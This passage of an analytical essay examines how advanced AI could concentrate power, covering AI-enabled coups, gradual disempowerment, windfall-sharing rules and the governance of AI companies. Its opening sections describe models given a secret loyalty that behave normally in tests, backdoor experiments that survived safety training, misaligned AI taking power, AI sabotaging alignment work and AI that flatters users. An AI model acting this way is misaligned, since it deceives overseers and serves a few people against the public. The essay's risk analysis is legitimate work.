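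An elected leader could escape democratic checks through steps that look legitimate for a long time. The government automates parts of its armed forces and ministries for good reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival country. The new systems follow orders from the top without checking whether those orders are lawful. Once the systems do enough of the work, the leader can ignore a court ruling or an election result, because the soldiers and officials who would have objected are no longer in their posts.

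The leaders of an AI company could try something similar from outside the government by giving their models a secret loyalty. Such a model would behave normally in tests but act for those leaders when it mattered. It could also help train its successors and pass the loyalty on, eventually to a model used by the armed forces. Experiments support part of this scenario. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

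Finally, a small group might have sole use of the most capable AI for some months. The group could run huge numbers of copies of it as strategists, hackers and weapons designers before acting openly, while everyone else relied on weaker systems.

None of these routes requires a fully automated army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. In 1920, Wolfgang Kapp had enough soldiers to take Berlin, but most of the civil servants and workers he needed to govern refused to cooperate. AI workers could do those jobs instead.

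Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the case rests on reasoning about future AI, with some support from experiments and the history of ordinary coups. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* reasonably objects that the plotters might not end up in charge. They would have to trust their AI completely, with few humans left to control it, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system (one with goals its makers did not intend) to take power for itself. A careful plotter might hesitate for that reason, but if the coup went ahead, voters would lose their power whether the plotters or the AI ended up in charge.

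The elected leader's route is slow and partly public, which offers a better defence. Legislatures pay for military equipment and can demand systems that obey the law as well as the commander. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one model does not spread to all of them. They also recommend that outsiders audit models for such loyalties and that AI projects share their most capable systems with more than one group. These measures are easiest to adopt while legislatures still have some power over the people the measures would restrain, so the order of events matters here too, on a shorter timescale.

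### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower process that nobody has to plan. Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and firms that refuse lose customers. As people earn a smaller share of total income, companies have less reason to make what people want. The state comes to depend on AI for revenue, administration and security. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing laws mean. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, and influences more of what they believe.

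These changes reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of the money can lobby for rules that suit them, and culture can shift until the new arrangement seems natural. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that people can't count on the state to check the economy, or on culture to check the state, because each can restrain the others only while it still responds to people itself. Citizens might still vote, but the politicians they elect would no longer understand or direct most of what the government does.

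The evidence is mainly historical. In an interview with Wilbin, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud points to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new source of wealth. Kings who had held absolute power became figureheads.

Norway's constitution still gives the king the power to choose the cabinet, but in practice parliament has controlled the choice since 1884. The people's vote could become a formality in the same way, without a constitutional amendment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows that formal authority could outlast real influence, but it counts the loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain that influence. Depending on AI does not by itself meet that condition, just as depending on electricity has not ended democracy.

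*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios leave their social mechanisms underdeveloped. This is a fair criticism of the cultural part of the story, where it is hard to say who would come to believe what, and why. It applies less to the state, where the mechanism has a precedent in Kuwait, whose merchants lost influence when the ruler stopped needing their taxes.

Davidson himself is one of the more persuasive critics. In rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that most people could lose their influence but asks why everyone would. If AI earns no wages, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and a group that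 small should be able to coordinate. He guesses that all humans losing power, even though developers have made AI do what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

He also sketches the most plausible version he can of the scenario he doubts. In it, about 20 companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users and plays down the risks. People get used to AI pursuing its own goals, and fewer and fewer insist on truthful systems. He finds this possible but not convincing, partly because millions of AI systems would be working on the alignment problem in the meantime. They would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work, and sabotage is a different danger from the one in this scenario.

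Davidson's criticism weakens the case that humanity as a whole will lose control, but citizens could still lose it to a few officials and owners. The result would be politics like that of the Gulf states, perhaps with less generosity toward citizens. Davidson calls this a real risk.

He is more hopeful that a slow process would leave time to respond. In the extreme case where everybody is losing power, everybody has a strong reason to stop the process. But if the people at the top are gaining power, they have no such reason, and others may not understand the problem until they have lost their own leverage. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That may well be true in law, but it doesn't explain why a government that didn't need its people would obey their vote.

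In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asks whether the outcome would be so bad. Economic growth has often reduced one group's relative power, and few people regret that the Industrial Revolution did this to aristocrats. But the aristocrats lost power to a larger part of the population, whereas here the many would lose it to a few people or to machines.

### The example with a different δ

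Caselli and Tesei's model can illustrate how better tools for staying in power would combine with a larger windfall, though their work is not about AI and the values here are invented. In the earlier example, δ (the effectiveness of spending on staying in power) was 0.2, and democracy survived as long as rents stayed below about 5.11.

Suppose that AI multiplies δ by five, through cheaper surveillance, persuasion and policing, and that every other value stays the same. The threshold becomes

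A0 = (1 − 0.45 − 0.45) / 0.45 = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 0.22

A country with rents of 4 was comfortably democratic before the change. It is now far above the limit, even though it has received no windfall. The next table adds the effect of higher rents.

| Rents | Challenger's chance at δ = 0.2 | Spent on staying in power at δ = 1 | Challenger's chance at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 4 | 50% | 2.13 | 6% |
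| 8 | 32% | 3.09 | 2% |
| 12 | 18% | 3.63 | 1% |

An incumbent with rents of 4 used to last two periods on average. With the new tools, the average rises to about 17 periods, or about 75 if rents also triple to 12. Above a δ of roughly 1.22, the threshold is negative, so an incumbent would cling to office for its status even without rents.

The example depends entirely on the assumption that AI helps incumbents more than it helps their opponents. If AI made voters and journalists so much harder to fool that δ fell to 0.1, the threshold would rise to about 11.2. The model provides no basis for judging which effect of AI is more likely.

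Data on past windfalls can't show whether democratic checks would survive one as large as AI might produce. Caselli and Tesei found no effect of windfalls in democracies, but most of the windfalls they studied were small. A country's main export commodity averaged 5.8% of GDP in their data, and a typical swing in price growth (one standard deviation) was 18.5 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives a windfall of about 1.1% of GDP. If half of American labour income moved to the owners of AI, the shift would be about 30% of GDP, nearly 30 times as much.

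When Caselli and Tesei kept only the 65 countries whose main export was largest relative to their economies, democracies still showed no sign of harm. This is good evidence that democracies can cope with ordinary commodity booms, including some fairly large ones, but the data include nothing like a windfall that also replaces the workforce.

### Why checks might hold anyway

Governments often obey rules that nobody could physically force them to obey. Courts have no armies, and no court enforces Norway's limit on spending from its oil fund. Botswana's president conceded defeat in 2024 before officials had finished counting the votes. People who have spent their lives in such a system may keep obeying it long after it stops being in their interest, and a new technology would not immediately change their beliefs.

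This might not last, because officials take their habits with them when they retire. If an AI system replaces an official, someone has to decide whether to train the same habits into it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make government AI comply automatically with court orders and congressional subpoenas, or report abuses to Congress. An AI official that could not disobey a judge would be better than a human official in that respect.

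AI could also greatly help the institutions that watch governments. Brazil's auditors inspected randomly chosen towns because they could not inspect them all. With capable AI, they could read all of every town's contracts each year, and a corrupt mayor who now hopes not to be picked would have to expect to be caught. Small opposition parties could estimate a budget's costs as thoroughly as a finance ministry does, and citizens who can't afford a lawyer could challenge an unlawful decision. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. It could read the legislation that no voter has time to read.

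The government would have the same tools, and probably more of them. The three Lawfare contributors think AI favours the executive by default, because a president can act as one person while Congress has hundreds of members and two hostile parties. The executive also has more uses for AI because it performs more tasks. Courts and legislatures would have to adopt AI deliberately and fast to keep up. Even then, auditors can only expose wrongdoing, and someone else has to be able to punish it.

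Competition may be a stronger protection. If several companies and governments hold AI of similar strength, none of them can easily take over, and each has reason to expose the others' plots. A hidden loyalty in one company's model is much less dangerous when rival models inspect it. This defence fails if one developer gets far ahead, or if the rivals merge or agree to cooperate.

Rivals who restrain one another do not necessarily protect the public. Saudi citizens gained no rights when the princes deposed their king in 1964. Rival owners of AI would protect the public only if they needed its support, as parties do when they compete for votes. A balance of power among five AI companies would be more like the Saudi arrangement than like party competition, unless voters could still decide which company won.

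### Who has a vote

Even perfect democratic checks would protect only the people who can use them. Norwegian voters control Norway's oil fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Employees of those companies have no say in the fund unless they are Norwegian. European households that paid very high prices for Norwegian gas in 2022 had no say either. Norway is a celebrated example of shared power, but that power is shared among less than 0.1% of the world's population.

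The country that holds superintelligence would be larger, but most people would still have no say in its government. If it were the United States, about 96% of humanity would live outside it. If it were China, nearly everyone would lack a say, since Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government either. If a company held the AI and its home government could not control it, that country's voters would have no say either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human influence from 0 to 1 and notes that the score does not specify how people share that influence. A world run by a few thousand humans could therefore score well.

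Oil windfalls did little to weaken democracy in other countries. Denmark paid more for petrol in the 1970s, but Danes kept their jobs and their government kept its tax base. AI could weaken democratic checks even in countries that receive none of the windfall. Suppose wages make up 60 of every 100 units of a country's income, and foreign AI replaces half of its workers for a fee of 10. Wages fall to 30, and 10 goes abroad. Local firms and their customers keep the other 20, which may make the country richer if it finds new uses for its workers. If it doesn't, half of its workforce has lost its bargaining power, and its parliament has no authority over the company that receives the fee.

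Such a country would have some options. It could tax AI services at home, refuse a licence or join with others to demand a share, much as oil-producing governments did when they renegotiated their contracts in the 1970s. But those governments owned oil that the companies could not get without them. Norway turned Phillips away in 1962 and lost nothing, because the oil and gas stayed under its seabed. Most countries have neither cheap electricity nor an important part of the chip industry, either of which might give them similar leverage, at least until someone built a substitute.

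People without a vote would then depend on the goodwill of those who have one. Norway gives about 1% of its national income in foreign aid, among the highest shares in the world, and the Storting can cut it in any budget. Recipients are in much the same position as a Gulf citizen with a comfortable allowance, except that a foreign electorate decides whether the money continues.

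## Which checks and sharing rules exist ahead of an AI windfall?

In 1969, Norway had an old parliament and had already claimed its oil for the public. The United States, home to the leading AI companies, also has an old legislature, but it has made no such claim on AI, and the models belong to private companies. Congress controls the federal budget, and the federal government gets most of its revenue by taxing ordinary people's earnings.

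The AI windfall has barely begun. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its cash flow for the first half of the year was only $3.9 billion. Investors who bought its shares in November are betting on much larger profits later. Norway similarly borrowed against its future oil income in the mid-1970s.

One sharing rule already applies in the United States, where the federal government taxes company profits at 21% and Congress decides how to spend the money. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%. Most of the other US arrangements are promises by companies or proposals to Congress. Because of the commitment problem, their value depends largely on who could cancel them.

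### What the companies have promised

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The amount depends on a company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band.

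| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. The 1% rate applies between $268 billion and $2,680 billion, and the 20% rate above that. In billions of dollars, the company owes

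1% × (2,680 − 268) + 20% × (5,000 − 2,680) = 24.12 + 464 = 488.12

or just under 10% of its profit. American corporate tax at today's rate would take $1,050 billion, more than twice as much. But the tax goes to one government, while the clause could send money to people anywhere.

The world economy is now worth roughly $120 trillion, so donations would start at a profit of about $120 billion a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, already earns about that much, mostly from advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI are far below that level.

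The proposal depends on companies signing early. For a company with a 1% chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost at about $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. If the profits were certain, the cost would be about $65 billion, and directors would have good reason to refuse. American courts also judge a corporate gift by what managers could expect when they promised it, so an early promise is easier to defend if shareholders challenge it.

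No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause. A company that did sign would still hold the money when payment fell due, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes, creative accounting and outright refusal. They also leave open who would distribute the donations. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing AI's profits and sharing decisions about AI as separate goals, and the clause covers only profits.

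OpenAI bound itself early by capping what investors could earn when it set up a for-profit arm in 2019. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, which Taylor (2025) valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. The foundation will get more shares if the company's value reaches a milestone.

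The effect depends on how much OpenAI earns. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $1.2 trillion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old rule and would receive $312 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rule and would receive $2.6 trillion from the stake, before any extra shares. The stake leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse off after a windfall from superintelligence.

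OpenAI argued that it needed to restructure to raise enough capital, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan in court, but they negotiated conditions and allowed it. The profit cap lasted six years and ended before OpenAI had any profits to share.

Anthropic has set aside shares for the public benefit but still controls them. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The fund holds 846.8 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These were worth about $70 billion at November's offer price of $83 a share. Anthropic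 says the fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations". But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so recipients would have no more say over it than Omanis have over the sultan's budget.

### Proposals for a public wealth fund

A government that owned AI shares would not have to rely on the companies' goodwill. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in April (Axios, *Trump*, 2026), and President Trump said he was looking into giving the public a stake. In one version under discussion, OpenAI would donate the shares and American households might receive a dividend (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July the stake under discussion was reportedly 5% of OpenAI (Abdullahi,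 2026).

These proposals differ greatly in size. Sanders expects a fund of up to $7 trillion, which could pay each American about $1,000 a year by distributing 5% of its value annually, according to Value the Markets' *Senator Sanders' Proposal for Public Ownership of AI Firms*. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June, so a 5% stake would have been worth $42.5 billion and, at the same payout rate, would have paid each American about $6 a year.

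Sanders's bill also aims to share power. The government would hold voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners. Sanders says this would let it "block decisions that hurt our citizens" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, 2026). An independent commission would manage the fund, which should make it harder for a president to use the shares for political ends.

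However, the bill carries the risk that, if the fund grew along with AI, the federal government could come to rely on its dividends and depend less on taxpayers. Norway's oil fund is already having this effect on a smaller scale.

Norway built its fund from petroleum income, as the Hoover Institution points out, while Sanders's fund would begin with shares that others already own. Shareholders would very likely sue, as opponents of Norway's waterfall laws did, and they might win.

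Congress has not passed the bill. In June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found no legal mechanism for any of these stakes. The government already owns shares in other companies, including Intel. According to Fortune (2026), the income from those shares goes back to the government with no use defined in advance, so a public stake in AI would not automatically pay the public anything.

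### Alaska's fund and its dividend

Alaska wrote its sharing rules before most of its oil money arrived. Companies found oil on state land at Prudhoe Bay in 1968 and paid the state $900 million for leases the next year. The legislature spent that money within a few years, so many Alaskans wanted to keep it from spending some of the later oil money. In 1976, a year before the pipeline opened, voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but not spend it.

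The yearly dividend came later and rests on an ordinary law. Alaska paid the first one, $1,000 a person, in 1982. Under the formula the state then used for more than three decades, each person receives

½ × 21% × (the fund's income over five years) / (number of eligible residents)

With a five-year income of $12 billion and 630,000 residents, for example, that comes to $2,000 each.

By 2016 the price of oil had fallen by more than half in two years, and Alaska had a budget deficit of several billion dollars. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of the formula amount of about $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the state to pay the full amount automatically.

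The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Wielechowski v. State* in August 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose. The 1976 amendment made an exception for royalties going into the fund, but the court found no exception for the income the fund earns. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year like any other spending, and the governor can veto it.

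The principal is safer than the dividend partly because changing the constitution would take two thirds of each house and a majority of voters, who receive the dividends. Politicians also only have to leave the principal alone, whereas they have to pay the dividend every year with money they could use for schools or to avoid new taxes. Alaska has no income tax or statewide sales tax, so if they pay a full dividend, they soon have to choose between spending cuts and an unpopular tax.

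Public support did not protect the dividend formula. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature still did not follow the formula.

Alaskans received less money when politicians cut their dividend in 2016, but they kept their power over the dividend because they elect those politicians. The court in effect protected the legislature's control of the budget. Norway's legislature also controls its oil money through the budget, and Norway has never paid its citizens a dividend.

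A US AI dividend would probably lack the constitutional protection that the principal of Alaska's Permanent Fund has and, like Alaska's dividend, depend on ordinary legislation. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states, so Congress would almost certainly create the dividend by ordinary law and could cut it the same way.

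| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Who could cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| US tax on company profits | 21% | Congress |
| Windfall Clause | No known signatory | Companies can decline to sign; one that had signed would have to break or evade a contract |
| OpenAI's cap on investors' profits | Abolished in October 2025 | OpenAI did, once two attorneys general agreed not to object |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | About 26% of the company | The foundation's directors could sell them, within the law on charities |
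| Anthropic's fund | About 5% of the company | Anthropic's board |
| Sanders's wealth fund | A bill | Any later Congress, if this one passed it |
| Alaska's principal | Intact | Two thirds of each house, plus the voters |
| Alaska's dividend | Paid, but below the old formula | The legislature or the governor, every year |

### Who can remove the people in charge?

At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company elects four of the seven directors. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that a special share owned jointly by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the other three. The ordinary shares, including those sold to the public in November and others the founders own, split the remaining 49.9%. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned buyers of ordinary shares in its filing that they "generally will not be able to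 affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote.

A majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the trust's four directors could do it without the founders' agreement. But in October one of their seats was empty, leaving them three of the six votes. The chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the share sale, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous loops (2026).

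The trust also faces a check on one of its four seats. A board committee can refuse the trust's choice and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on that committee. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

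Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Their power will grow if the founders leave, because the founders' special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining. A Gulf ruling family can also depose a ruler. Unlike the ruler's relatives, Anthropic's trustees have no money at stake, but the public did not choose them either.

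OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove every company director as long as it holds a special class of stock, under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety standards. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be overruling themselves, although the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the company.

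OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement about safety. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. They had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company could not run without its staff and its investors' money. By contrast, when Norway's government replaced Statoil's board in 1987, the chief executive resigned and did not return.

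Voters have limited, indirect influence over OpenAI because Californians and Delawareans elect their attorneys general, who can enforce the conditions it agreed to in 2025. Meta and Alphabet have no comparable public agreement. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

### What the state laws require

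Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. All three deal with safety and place their main duties on the largest developers.

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
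| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these laws gives the public a share of AI income or lets a state replace a company's managers. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a model secretly loyal to its company's leaders might not count as a catastrophic risk until it had hurt someone.

The laws can still provide one kind of check by exposing wrongdoing. An engineer who found a secret loyalty in a model would have some legal protection for reporting a serious danger, and Illinois's auditors will do a small part of the job that Norway's auditor general does for the Storting. But the Storting can respond to a bad report by removing ministers, while these states can mostly just impose fines. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue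 at its third-quarter rate.

State legislatures could repeal these laws, and Congress could override all of them at once. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Measured against Norway

Four features mattered most in Norway: parliament controlled the budget, the public owned the resource, the government published its accounts, and elected politicians could remove the managers.

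| | Legislature decides how to spend the income | Public owns the source | Published accounts | Elected politicians can remove managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alaska's oil and fund | Yes, except the principal | Yes, on state land | Yes | The governor appoints the fund's trustees |
| Anthropic | Only the tax it pays | No | Yes, since it sold shares to the public | No |
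| OpenAI | Only the tax it pays | No | Limited | No, though attorneys general can enforce conditions |
| Sanders's bill | Congress would write the fund's rules | Half of each company | Likely | Public directors could block a decision but not dismiss anyone alone |
| State AI laws | No | No | Safety documents, not finances | No |

Anthropic's published accounts are valuable because they let anyone see how large the windfall is becoming, which a legislature needs to know before taxing it. But only the founders and the trust can act on them inside the company, although investors receive the same accounts.

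Public ownership is the hardest feature to add late. Norway took nothing from any company when it claimed its seabed in 1963, because nobody had found oil there. Half of Anthropic alone is worth about $700 billion at the November offer price. Its owners can hire lawyers and lobbyists to oppose a public claim, and a public stake will cost more as the company's value rises.
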